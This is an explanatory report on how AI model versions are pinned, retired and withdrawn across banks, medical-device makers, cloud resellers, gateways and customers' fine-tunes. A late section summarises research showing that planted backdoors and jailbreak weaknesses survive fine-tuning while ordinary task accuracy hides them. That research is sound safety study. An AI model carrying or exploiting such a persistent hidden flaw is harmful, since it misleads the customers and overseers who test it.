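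DORA could also slow a withdrawal. For important functions, a firm's contract must include an adequate transition period after termination, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This protects a bank whose supplier drops it as a customer. It may not protect a bank that keeps its contract but loses one model version, because the supplier could argue that a newer model provides the same service. A bank that wants six more months of a particular snapshot would be wise to write that into the contract, and a provider that agrees would be wise to add an exception for dangerous flaws.

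### One change of version at a bank

Suppose a Canadian bank uses a pinned version of a model to draft replies to customers' complaints, and staff check every draft before sending it. The provider announces that it will retire that version in 60 days. OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, distinguishes the model's owner, who coordinates its development and upkeep, from the reviewer, who examines it, and the approver, who decides whether the bank may use it.

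The owner first checks the inventory, which should show every place the bank uses the snapshot. The bank then classifies the change. OSFI expects a firm to update a model's risk rating if the model has changed materially in substance or use. The use here is the same, but the new snapshot has different weights and could handle any complaint differently, so the bank could hardly treat the change as trivial. The human check keeps the risk lower than it would be for an agent that paid refunds by itself. The OCC's examiners make a similar distinction with four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest tier is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data.

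The next step is revalidation. A reviewer can study the data and reasoning behind a credit model built in-house, but usually can't see the weights or training data of a purchased language model. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold such material, but it still expects banks to validate the vendor models its guidance covers. With a language model, the reviewer has to rely mostly on the provider's documentation and the same kind of test results any careful customer would gather during a migration.

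The approver, often a committee, then decides, and can attach conditions such as limiting the new model to simple complaints for a month. After approval, engineers change the model name and watch the first replies closely. The bank keeps the old snapshot in its inventory, marked as decommissioned. If somebody discovers a year later that the old model gave customers wrong advice about deadlines, the bank can work out which replies to check.

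The US guidance sets no time limit for validation, and banks rarely publish how long their reviews take. Tursio's migrations took weeks or months, and a bank has extra steps. The invented figures below illustrate how those steps could add up.

| Step | Ordinary route | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|
| Find uses and classify the change | 5 days | 1 day |
| Owner's tests | 15 days | 4 days |
| Independent review | 20 days | Finished after release |
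| Wait for approval | 15 days | 1 day |
| Release | 10 days | 1 day |
| Total | 65 days | 7 days |

The ordinary route takes five days longer than the notice period, partly because a committee that meets once a month adds an average wait of 15 days. If the committee met weekly, the average wait would fall to about four days and the total to 54 days, just within the notice period. Six months' notice would leave nearly four months to spare, even with monthly meetings.

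A shortage of reviewers could cause a longer delay. If the bank used the same snapshot in 20 applications and its reviewers could handle five at a time, the reviews alone would take four rounds of 20 days each, or 80 days. A bank that had rated the risk of each application well could review the most consequential ones first and switch the others off until their turn came.

The Federal Reserve gives the urgent route some support. It accepts that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank considers the model's limitations, tells the people affected and adds controls such as limits on use. Its guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank could sensibly take the same approach there. Staff already check every draft from the complaints tool, which provides much of the protection.

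The bank could also switch the old model off before a replacement is ready. Staff would then write replies by hand, and customers would wait longer. If the model had been inventing legal deadlines, a slower reply would be better than a wrong one. The 65 days are therefore how long it takes to restore the automated service. They add to the effective rollback time only if the bank keeps the flawed model running in the meantime.

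### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Medical-device makers have a stronger legal reason to pin. In the United States, much of the software that helps diagnose or treat patients counts as a medical device, and its maker often needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The usual route, the 510(k), requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

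If a device depends on an outside language model, a new snapshot could be such a change. With an alias, the supplier could alter the product overnight, before the device maker had a chance to test the result or ask the FDA. Pinning prevents most of this until the supplier retires the snapshot.

A new clearance may not arrive before the old model is retired. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. Ninety days is a month longer than Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice, and the maker also needs time to test a replacement and prepare the submission. With six months' notice from OpenAI, the maker would have about three months for that work.

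Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the maker follows the authorised plan, it can later make the changes described there without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

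Software might, for example, read radiology reports and flag those that mention a lung nodule needing follow-up. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain the model on reports from more hospitals, provided the new version finds at least 97% of the nodules in a fixed test set and raises few false alarms. If the new version passes, the maker can release it at once; otherwise, the maker keeps the old one.

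Replacing a supplier's language model fits this scheme poorly. The FDA expects the maker to specify changes it can verify and to describe the data and methods used to retrain the model. A maker that buys access through an API can't describe a model its supplier hasn't built yet, and may never learn how the supplier trained it. A plan might still work for a narrow task such as flagging nodules in reports, where the maker could test any new model on the same reports. A plan would be much harder to make work for software that gives open-ended medical advice, because no fixed set of questions covers everything a patient might ask. Even for the narrow task, the FDA's acceptance would depend on the device and the evidence.

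The law also lets the FDA authorise a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes, which presupposes that the maker can keep using the current version. If the supplier retires the old snapshot and the replacement fails the plan's tests, the maker has no approved version left to run and would have to suspend the feature or seek clearance for something else.

A medical-device maker can prevent a supplier from retiring its model by running one with downloadable weights, but then the supplier can't repair the model if it proves dangerous. Strict control of changes may therefore push some firms towards the copies that are hardest to withdraw. Banks have a weaker incentive to do the same, since a model on their own servers stays the same until they change it.

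A manufacturer can stop a faulty device much faster than it can change one. It doesn't need the FDA's permission to turn off a dangerous feature, but if it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report this to the agency within 10 working days of starting.

### Whether the rules slow withdrawal

Regulation can't be the main reason for pinning in general, because firms outside these rules pin too. The developers who complained about losing Gemini and GPT models mostly wanted their products to keep working. US banks will provide a partial test, because the federal guidance has excluded language models since April 2026. If the guidance was their main reason for pinning those models, they should now be pinning less. They may not change quickly, because years of SR 11-7 have left them with internal policies and committees that remain in place after the guidance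 changes. For device makers, who may need a new clearance for each snapshot, the rules are a more direct cause.

Some of the same rules should help a firm stop a flawed model sooner. Monitoring helps the firm detect the flaw earlier, and naming an owner with authority to suspend the model speeds up the decision. Engineers can use an inventory to find which applications to change. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes an inventory that would link each use of AI to its owner, its provider and its fail-over arrangements (what takes over when the model stops). For the more consequential uses, the OCC suggests that banks test how they would suspend a system and carry on without it.

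Banks don't seem ready to shut down a malfunctioning AI model. In a June 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, cited by the software vendor CIMCON, 72% said they were least prepared for kill-switch protocols or regulatory reporting of AI failures. That answer combined two problems, and a bank may know how to switch off a chatbot without knowing which regulator to tell. The survey therefore doesn't support CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a malfunctioning AI system. Still, it suggests that many banks have not practised stopping a model.

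Validation is most likely to cause delay when a flaw is tolerable. Suppose the complaints model is sometimes too apologetic. The bank won't shut it off for that, and its committee has no reason to meet early, so the old snapshot stays in use until the bank approves the new one or the provider retires the old one. But if the model starts revealing one customer's details to another, the bank can suspend it that afternoon, provided someone on duty has the authority and knows how.

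## Who can switch off a model on another company's cloud

A bank that suspends a flawed model stops only its own requests. Other customers keep getting answers until somebody stops the servers running the model. On a cloud platform, that may be up to the model's developer, the cloud company or either of them.

### Who runs each copy

Google Cloud sells an "Anthropic managed" version of Claude and a "Google managed" version, which Google runs. Anthropic can stop serving a model on the Anthropic managed version, as it can on its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry.

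The company that operates a model doesn't have to own the hardware it runs on. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the version that Anthropic manages runs on Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Foundry, customers can choose between Microsoft's hardware and Anthropic's for some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic lists every Fable and Mythos model sold there as running only on its own hardware, so it can withdraw those models without changing anything on Microsoft's servers.

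Even where Anthropic runs the model, the cloud company can usually cut off access. AWS handles logins, permissions and billing for Claude Platform on AWS, so if it stopped accepting customers' credentials, they would lose the model even with Anthropic's servers still running. Either company can therefore end that service, but only AWS can end service on Bedrock. In the table below, "probably" marks an inference from the general arrangement.

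| Copy | Who runs the model | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic or AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Anthropic; probably Google |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic; probably Microsoft |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft; unclear for OpenAI |
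| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Probably AWS | Probably AWS |

Customers on Google Cloud can tell from their own code whether Google or Anthropic manages their Claude service. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* shows programs connecting through a component called `AnthropicVertex`, while the Anthropic-managed version uses `AnthropicGoogleCloud`. When a model is about to retire, Anthropic emails only customers with active deployments on its own API. It tells customers on cloud platforms, including platforms it operates, to look up the date themselves.

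### The wall around Bedrock

According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region, and Bedrock staff own and operate it. After the developer delivers the model, AWS copies the developer's software into the account, which the developer can't access. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* calls this "zero operator access". Anthropic can't log in to stop a server or delete the weights, and it can't check directly that AWS has done so.

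Customers value this separation because it also keeps the developer from seeing their prompts. Google Cloud promotes its own managed version of Claude for "in-boundary data processing". InfoQ (2026) quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer who expected Anthropic's role on Foundry to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and said OpenAI's models there were much easier to get approved. Careful customers may therefore prefer the copies that the developer can't switch off itself. That does little harm in an emergency if the cloud company acts quickly when asked.

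Anthropic keeps some commercial influence over Bedrock. Customers apparently need Anthropic's approval to send more than 5 million tokens a minute to Claude on the Mantle endpoint. AWS also says that, under its rules for older models, the developer moves a model into its notice period. Anthropic can therefore start the notice period for Claude on Bedrock, but AWS has promised customers how long it will last.

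### OpenAI's models on other clouds

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Foundry, according to InfoQ. Microsoft lists them as "sold by Azure", while Claude comes from a partner through Microsoft's marketplace. An insurer that uses both GPT and Claude in the same Foundry account therefore depends on a different operator for each.

Microsoft's servers need a working copy of the weights to run OpenAI's models. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI could disable that copy without Microsoft, so a customer would be wise to assume that withdrawing a model from Foundry requires Microsoft to act.

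AWS probably runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock too, since its description of the deployment accounts makes no exception for them. But AWS follows OpenAI's own terms on when to retire GPT-6.1 Sol there. A cloud company can evidently run a model and still follow the developer's timetable, so where the two companies have different retirement dates, they have chosen to.

### Whether the cloud company has to comply

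Customers who use another developer's model on Bedrock may have to accept that developer's licence as well as Amazon's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names AI21 Labs, for example, as the seller of its own models. The licence and terms govern what the customer may do. AWS's obligations to a developer that asks it to withdraw a model would be in the agreement between the two companies, and such agreements aren't fully public.

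AWS revoked access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, but in its notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), it cited compliance with a US export control directive as the reason. The case therefore doesn't settle whether AWS must comply with a request that isn't backed by a government order.

Amazon could also have acted first, since it had reported the flaw and ran the copy on Bedrock. Nothing public suggests that it blocked the model on its own servers before Anthropic asked. Its contract with Anthropic may have prevented it from doing so, or Amazon may have seen little point in blocking one copy while Anthropic kept serving the others.

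### Routine retirements on separate dates

In routine retirements, the cloud copy often stays available months longer than the developer's own, but sometimes it ends first. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's own retirement dates with those of the companies that run the other copies. The Bedrock dates come from AWS's current list, except the date for Claude Opus 4, which comes from an earlier one. The Google dates are for the Google-managed version and come from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*. The Foundry dates are those Microsoft had set by June 2026, and it may have changed some since.

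| Model | Developer's own end date | End date elsewhere | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Bedrock, 14 October 2026 | 121 later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock, 8 January 2027 | 156 later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock, 8 April 2027 | 129 later |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | Bedrock in Mumbai, Singapore and London, 13 November 2026 | 480 later |
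| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | Bedrock, 31 May 2026 | 15 earlier |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | Google Cloud, 11 May 2026 | 81 later |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | Google Cloud, 5 July 2026 | 136 later |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | Google Cloud, 1 August 2025 | 157 earlier |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Foundry, 6 February 2027 | 57 later |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | Foundry, 16 October 2026 | 56 earlier |
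| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Foundry, 14 October 2026 | 92 earlier |

These gaps show that the companies keep separate schedules, but a cloud company may still be able to act in an emergency. AWS kept Claude Sonnet 4 for four months after Anthropic retired it, but cut off Fable 5 the same evening Anthropic asked.

For Claude on Bedrock, the gap has two parts:

gap = days by which AWS's announcement followed Anthropic's + (AWS's notice − Anthropic's notice)

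Both companies announced the end of Sonnet 4 on 14 April 2026, but AWS gave 183 days' notice and Anthropic gave 62, so AWS's retirement date is 121 days later. AWS announced the end of Opus 4.1 33 days after Anthropic did and gave 123 days more notice, so its date is 156 days later. Opus 4 ended sooner on Bedrock because AWS announced its retirement 195 days before Anthropic did, which more than offset AWS's longer notice.

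The gaps on Foundry arise instead because Microsoft usually sets a model's shutdown date at launch, while OpenAI chooses its own later. OpenAI is shutting down o3 and GPT-5 on the same day, although o3 is almost four months older. On Foundry, o3 therefore ends about eight weeks before OpenAI's date and GPT-5 about eight weeks after it.

Some published retirement dates do not fit together well. In June 2026 Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o mini on 1 October and recommended replacing it with GPT-4.1 mini, which it planned to retire 13 days later. Microsoft also listed 19 October as the end date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on Foundry, although Anthropic runs these models and says Foundry follows its own schedule. Anthropic still listed all three as available there more than a month after that date.

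When a cloud reseller retires a model later than its developer does, a mild flaw that nobody treats as an emergency stays in use longer. For example, if Sonnet 4 had sometimes omitted exclusions from claims summaries, an insurer on Anthropic's API would have had to stop using the model by 15 June. A competitor on Bedrock could have kept using it until October, unless somebody warned the company about the flaw.

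AWS also sets end dates region by region, and says a model becomes unavailable "on, or soon after" its date. A flawed model that has stopped working in Tokyo may therefore still be available in São Paulo.

### The several endings of GPT-4o

GPT-4o shows how far apart the dates for one model name can be, even within a single company.

| Where | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
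| Foundry, standard regional deployments of the May and August 2024 versions | 31 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT, in business, enterprise and education customers' custom versions | 3 April 2026 |
| Foundry, remaining deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US agencies, November 2024 version | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 |

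A provider's own API can be the last large service to drop a model. OpenAI will have kept GPT-4o on its API for 335 days after removing it from ChatGPT for most users. Microsoft planned to retire its last commercial GPT-4o deployments 105 days before OpenAI's API retirement date, and the August 2024 version on standard regional deployments 289 days before that date.

The model in ChatGPT also differed from the dated snapshots because OpenAI had updated it separately. The sycophantic update of April 2025 was one of those changes. A flaw introduced that way might never reach the API, in which case OpenAI would only have to remove it from ChatGPT. If the flaw were in the weights of the August 2024 snapshot, OpenAI would have to withdraw the snapshot from its API, and Microsoft would have to withdraw it from Foundry.

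### Government clouds and isolated networks

Models tend to reach government clouds late. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the date 19 February 2025 in its name but reached AWS GovCloud only on 10 July, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025). AWS set the model's GovCloud end date at 30 July 2026, 161 days after Anthropic retired it. The late arrival accounts for much of that gap, since the model was due to spend only 385 days on GovCloud.

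After removing the model from GovCloud, AWS kept it in Mumbai and London until 13 November. AWS retired Claude 3 Haiku on GovCloud on the same day as in most of its commercial regions.

As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to keep GPT-4.1 on Azure Government until 14 October 2027, a year longer than on its commercial cloud and nine months longer than OpenAI planned to keep it on its own API. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each had the same end date on both Microsoft clouds. Microsoft had named GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4o on the government cloud, which may be why it planned to keep GPT-4.1 there longer.

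Stopping a model on these government clouds is probably no harder technically than on commercial ones, because AWS and Microsoft run both, but finding a substitute can be harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had approval for sensitive civilian data and for two levels of Defense Department work, and an agency that lost it could move only to another model with the approvals the agency needed. If the agency had no other model ready, it would have a strong reason to ask for a delay.

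Some organisations run models on networks with no internet connection. Google, for instance, sells Gemini for use on equipment in a customer's own building, which can be fully disconnected. Neither the developer nor a cloud company can remotely stop a model on such a network, so they have to contact the people who run the site.

On an isolated network, switching a model off can be faster than repairing it. An administrator with the authority to stop the service can do so after a phone call. A repair such as a new safety classifier has to arrive on a disk or through another controlled transfer, then pass the site's checks. If the site accepts new software once a month, the repair could wait weeks. The developer can't see the network's traffic, so it would have to trust the customer's word that the old model had stopped.

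### Gateways and second resales

A gateway can keep offering a model until every supplier it uses has lost it, so a gateway with two suppliers can undo a partial withdrawal. LLM Gateway had routes to Claude through both Anthropic and Bedrock. If Anthropic had stopped a model on its own API before AWS acted, such a gateway could have sent the requests to Bedrock instead. The flawed model would have kept much of its traffic, and customers might not have noticed the change. Some gateways also store answers to avoid paying twice for the same question, so they can keep returning a model's answers after it has been withdrawn.

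Resale becomes harder to trace when the weights are downloadable, because each seller can run its own copy. In June 2026, Microsoft listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b twice on Foundry. Microsoft sold one version itself, with no end date. The other came from Fireworks, a company that hosts models for other developers, and was due to retire on 1 July. A customer who lost the Fireworks version could have moved to Microsoft's and kept any flaws in the weights.

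### Downloadable weights and the Gemma case

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can stop offering the file, publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to remove the old one, but can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The effective rollback time then has no upper limit, so the share of use still on the flawed version is a more useful measure, though nobody can count private use reliably.

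Hosting companies retire downloadable models. AWS, for example, plans to stop serving several of Meta's Llama models on 30 March 2027. A customer who wants to keep using one can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, but must find the hardware. Most ordinary businesses would rather switch models than buy servers, so this option matters more to someone who wants the flawed behaviour.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio shows how narrow a withdrawal can be. Gemma is a family of downloadable Google models, and AI Studio is Google's website for trying models out. At the end of October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google took Gemma off AI Studio, saying that non-developers had been using it there to ask factual questions, which it wasn't meant for.

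After removing Gemma from AI Studio, Google kept it available to developers through its API, and copies already downloaded were unaffected. In the autumn of 2026 AWS was still serving three sizes of Gemma 3 in ten regions, with an end date of 30 March 2027, nearly 17 months after the AI Studio removal. Google had not announced a general withdrawal, so AWS had no evident reason to act sooner.

The removal was sensible if the main danger was that casual users would believe what Gemma told them, because it made the model harder to reach for people who would visit a website but not write a program. It did not fix the model's tendency to invent accusations, and a developer could still build a public chatbot on the same weights. A developer could also have already trained its own version of Gemma under a new name, with no obvious link to the model Google had removed.

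## What happens to customers' fine-tuned versions

When a host retires a base model, customers' fine-tuned versions of it may keep running. OpenAI ends both at the same time, while Microsoft, which sells many of the same models, keeps the fine-tunes running for about another year. A flawed base model can therefore stay in use through its fine-tunes after it is retired, and how long depends mostly on the host's policy.

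### Why an adapter needs its base model

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Many fine-tunes leave these matrices unchanged and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. For one matrix, the result is

W = W₀ + BA

W₀, the base model's matrix, has *d* rows and *k* columns. Training on the customer's data changes only B (*d* × *r*) and A (*r* × *k*), where the rank *r* is a small number chosen before training. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

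When an input *x* reaches this part of the model, the computer calculates

Wx = W₀x + BAx

The customer's part, BAx, is a correction to the base model's output, so the host has to run the base weights as well to serve the insurer's fine-tune. Google Cloud describes a tuned Gemini model as combining the newly learned parameters with the original model.

Every fine-tuned version therefore inherits a flaw in W₀ unless BA happens to cancel it. If the insurer trained on well-written summaries, for example, its version might leave out exclusions less often than the base model does. But the insurer is unlikely to have included examples that correct a flaw it didn't know about.

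Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the host stores a complete altered copy for the customer. Google Cloud notes that full fine-tuning takes more computing power to train and serve. The altered copy would still run if the host deleted the base model, but it may have the same flaw because its training started from the base weights.

A host can thus call a model "retired" when it has only stopped accepting requests for the base model. If Microsoft serves its GPT-4o fine-tunes as adapters, it has to keep the GPT-4o weights on its servers until the last fine-tune stops running.

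### When fine-tunes end

The main hosts have different rules, and some of them apply only to certain models.

| Host and models | When fine-tunes stop | When new training stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | With the base model | 6 January 2027 at the latest for self-serve customers |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | About a year after the base model | For existing customers, at least six months after the base model retires |
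| Microsoft Foundry, Mistral Large 2411 | With the base model | Not stated |
| Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 (AWS) | Apparently with the base model | When the notice period begins |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | With the base model in the cases Google has listed | One month before the base model retires |

OpenAI will shut down fine-tunes of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, along with the base models. It may have been more lenient in the past. In the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, started by Ash_Alliants, another user posted an unofficial list of fine-tunes of two GPT-3.5 snapshots that OpenAI apparently kept running after it shut down their base models in September 2024.

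Microsoft says fine-tunes of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o can run on its cloud until 1 October 2027. That is a year after the base model's final date there and 260 days after OpenAI stops serving the fine-tunes it hosts. Fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 also get an extra year, until 14 October 2027.

Existing customers can also keep training new variants of GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027. The number of variants with a base model's flaw can therefore grow for six months after Microsoft retires that model.

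Microsoft has treated extended support for fine-tunes as a selling point. In February 2026 an employee, davevoutila (2026), wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. He or she invited others to start fine-tuning them before a cut-off on 31 March. The fine-tunes were then due to end on 31 March 2027. By May Microsoft had postponed that date to October for everyone, though it doesn't grant extensions to individual customers.

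The extra year doesn't apply to every model on Foundry. When Microsoft retired Mistral's Large 2411 model on 30 January 2026, the retirement also affected fine-tunes, according to *Microsoft is retiring Mistral-large-2411 on Azure AI Foundry on January 30, 2026* (2026), a notice from the gateway software company Portkey.

AWS limits new copies more tightly on Bedrock. Once the notice period begins, a customer can't train another variant or reserve more capacity, but it can still create on-demand deployments of variants it has already trained and use capacity it has already reserved. AWS urges customers to move their customised deployments before the base model's end date, so the fine-tunes presumably stop working then too.

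Google's rule is harder to find. *Vertex*, a customer's post on Google Cloud's community forum, reproduces a 2025 email from Google that listed the fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 for discontinuation on 24 September 2025, the same day as the base models. The email didn't mention fine-tunes of the older Gemini 1.5 Flash 001, and someone replied that the customer should watch the release notes.

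Other customers' experience suggests that Google applies the same rule more widely. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal reported that Google's console gave a tuned model the same expiry date as its base model, 5 February 2026. Google Cloud later postponed the base model's retirement to 1 June, and the tuned model's date presumably moved with it. In *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, a customer with a tuned model on the Gemini API got an error saying that the base model could not be found.

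Of these hosts, only Microsoft clearly gives fine-tunes extra time beyond the base model's retirement date. This lengthens the effective rollback time by a year, but its effect on total exposure depends on how much traffic the fine-tunes handle. If they handled 2% of all requests to a flawed model, the extra 365 days would add about seven days (0.02 × 365) to the traffic-weighted average. The 2% is hypothetical, because Microsoft hasn't published the share of GPT-4o traffic that goes to fine-tunes.

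### Retraining on a new base model

Microsoft announced that it was giving GPT-4o fine-tunes extra time because not every customer could retrain and evaluate their models in the few months left before the base model retired. Retraining is often the easier step. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, and a customer can start the job by choosing a base model and uploading a file in a web form.

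Before retraining on the new base model, the customer has to find its training examples and check that they are still correct. An insurer that trained its version two years ago may have changed its policies since. It may also have used the old model to draft the example summaries and had staff correct them. If the old model left out exclusions and staff missed some of the omissions, the insurer would train the same flaw into the new model, even though the new base never had it.

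Then the insurer has to repeat the evaluation that any migration needs, and also test a newer model without fine-tuning. That model might now do the job as well as the old fine-tune, which would save the insurer from retraining at every retirement. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI gave developers a similar reason for winding down its fine-tuning service, saying that newer models reduce the need for it.

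Some customers would lose cost savings and speed as well as quality. Microsoft says Docusign, which makes software for signing and managing documents, cut its cost per document by more than half and doubled its speed with fine-tuned models. A fine-tune can also work with a short prompt, because its weights already reflect the instructions and examples. A customer that goes back to an ordinary model may have to send them with every request and pay for the extra tokens.

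Sometimes customers have no successor model to fine-tune. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a customer who was running a production service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2026. At the time, Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June, but customers couldn't yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model. Google opened fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash in preview that June. Google Cloud restricted the training to one American and one European region, and neither model was a Pro model like the customer's.

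A new base model can be tunable but lack a feature the customer needs. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* describes another customer who, in September, was using a tuned model to process requests in large batches. Google didn't support batch processing for tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards, so the customer could find no equivalent to move to. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) said that the Gemini API had had no tunable model since May 2025, and directed customers to Google Cloud.

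OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to train, but they can use existing fine-tunes until OpenAI retires the base models.

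For many customers, a new fine-tuned version will last only days. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer wrote that GPT-4.1 variants were the only choice for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, so a version trained on 5 January would last nine days. The developer also asked whether the money spent on a fine-tune was wasted once its base model was retired. In most cases the customer would lose the trained version but keep its training examples and tests, which it could use with another supplier.

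Closing the service should eventually make OpenAI's models easier to withdraw, since there will be fewer customised copies whose owners need more time. In the short run it may make withdrawal harder, because customers that can't train a replacement at OpenAI have more reason to ask for dedicated capacity after the shutdown, or to move to Microsoft and keep using the old base model there.

### Whether a flaw survives fine-tuning

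Researchers have tested several kinds of flaw, mostly on models with downloadable weights, because they need access to the weights before and after training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as giving too much weight to an irrelevant number. It traced the biases mainly to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and found that fine-tuning could shift them. The experiments on random variation covered only two base models and two sets of training instructions, and used adapters to save money. Still, these biases are closer to sycophancy or careless summarising than most tested flaws are.

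Weaknesses to misuse also carry over. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested five fine-tuned variants of each of several base models and found that they inherited the base models' vulnerability to jailbreaks. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a flaw in a model and then fine-tuned the model to classify news stories. The flaw still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a customer that tested only that task would have had no reason to suspect a flaw.

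Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses that the base model didn't have. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialised for computer security, with its base model. Fine-tuning had mostly concentrated and specialised structures already in the base. The fine-tuned model was better at classifying the kinds of input it had trained on, but small changes that preserved an input's meaning could mislead it, and standard tests didn't reveal this. The study recommends running both models on the same inputs to find where behaviour changed most, then testing those areas with reworded inputs.

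There is less direct evidence on how well a base model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. None of these four studies measured how often a model still refused dangerous requests after a business had trained it on ordinary material such as claims letters. Hosts don't seem to assume that the safeguards survive. On Foundry, when a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft runs a safety evaluation before the partly trained model can be used. That should catch a version that has plainly stopped refusing, but Microsoft can't test for a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

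Because the results vary, a host that learns of a flaw in a base model can't assume that every fine-tune has it to the same degree. Testing 500 fine-tunes with 200 requests each would produce 100,000 answers to judge. If a program can recognise the flaw, as it can with working attack code, judging them may take hours. If a person needs three minutes per answer, as with the insurer's summaries, it would take 5,000 hours. For a dangerous flaw, the host would do better to treat every fine-tune as affected until its customer shows that it is safe.

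### Moving a customer's changes to a repaired base model

If a provider corrected the base weights, it would be convenient to keep each customer's training and replace only what lies underneath. Researchers have tried this by treating fine-tuning as a difference between two sets of weights and adding that difference to the new base model:

new fine-tune = new base + (old fine-tune − old base)

For an adapter, the part in brackets is BA, so the new matrix is W₀′ + BA, where W₀′ is the corrected base matrix. The calculation needs no training data and little computing power.

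*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tested the addition across successive versions of downloadable models. Without further training, the result often performed about as well as the newer version's own fine-tuned model. This is encouraging, but the method may still fail in cases that matter to a customer.

The customer's changes were fitted to the old base and may not suit the new one. Suppose the task works best when a certain weight is 10. The old base had 7, so training added 3. If the new base already has 9, adding 3 gives 12, which is too high. Adding the customer's changes could also undo a repair. If a weight of 7 caused a flaw and the provider lowered it to 4, a customer's change of +3 would put it back to 7. Real flaws usually involve many weights, so the repair would seldom be undone this exactly, but a customer would still need to test for the original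 flaw after the transfer.

*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) is less optimistic about moving small adapters directly, which it says causes a significant drop in performance. It proposes a training method, Trans-PEFT, that makes adapters depend less on details likely to change in the next version. In tests with seven base models and 12 datasets, this improved results by up to 30% over direct transfer. However, the customer has to use the method when first training the adapter, so it can't fix one that already exists.

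Another obstacle is that two models can do similar work with their internal units in a different order, so adding the old changes position by position would alter the wrong units. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) uses re-basin, which lines up the corresponding units before adding the changes. If the models have different numbers of layers, the paper suggests removing some from the larger model or repeating the last one in the smaller. Even then, according to the paper, somebody has to check the new model for errors and biases.

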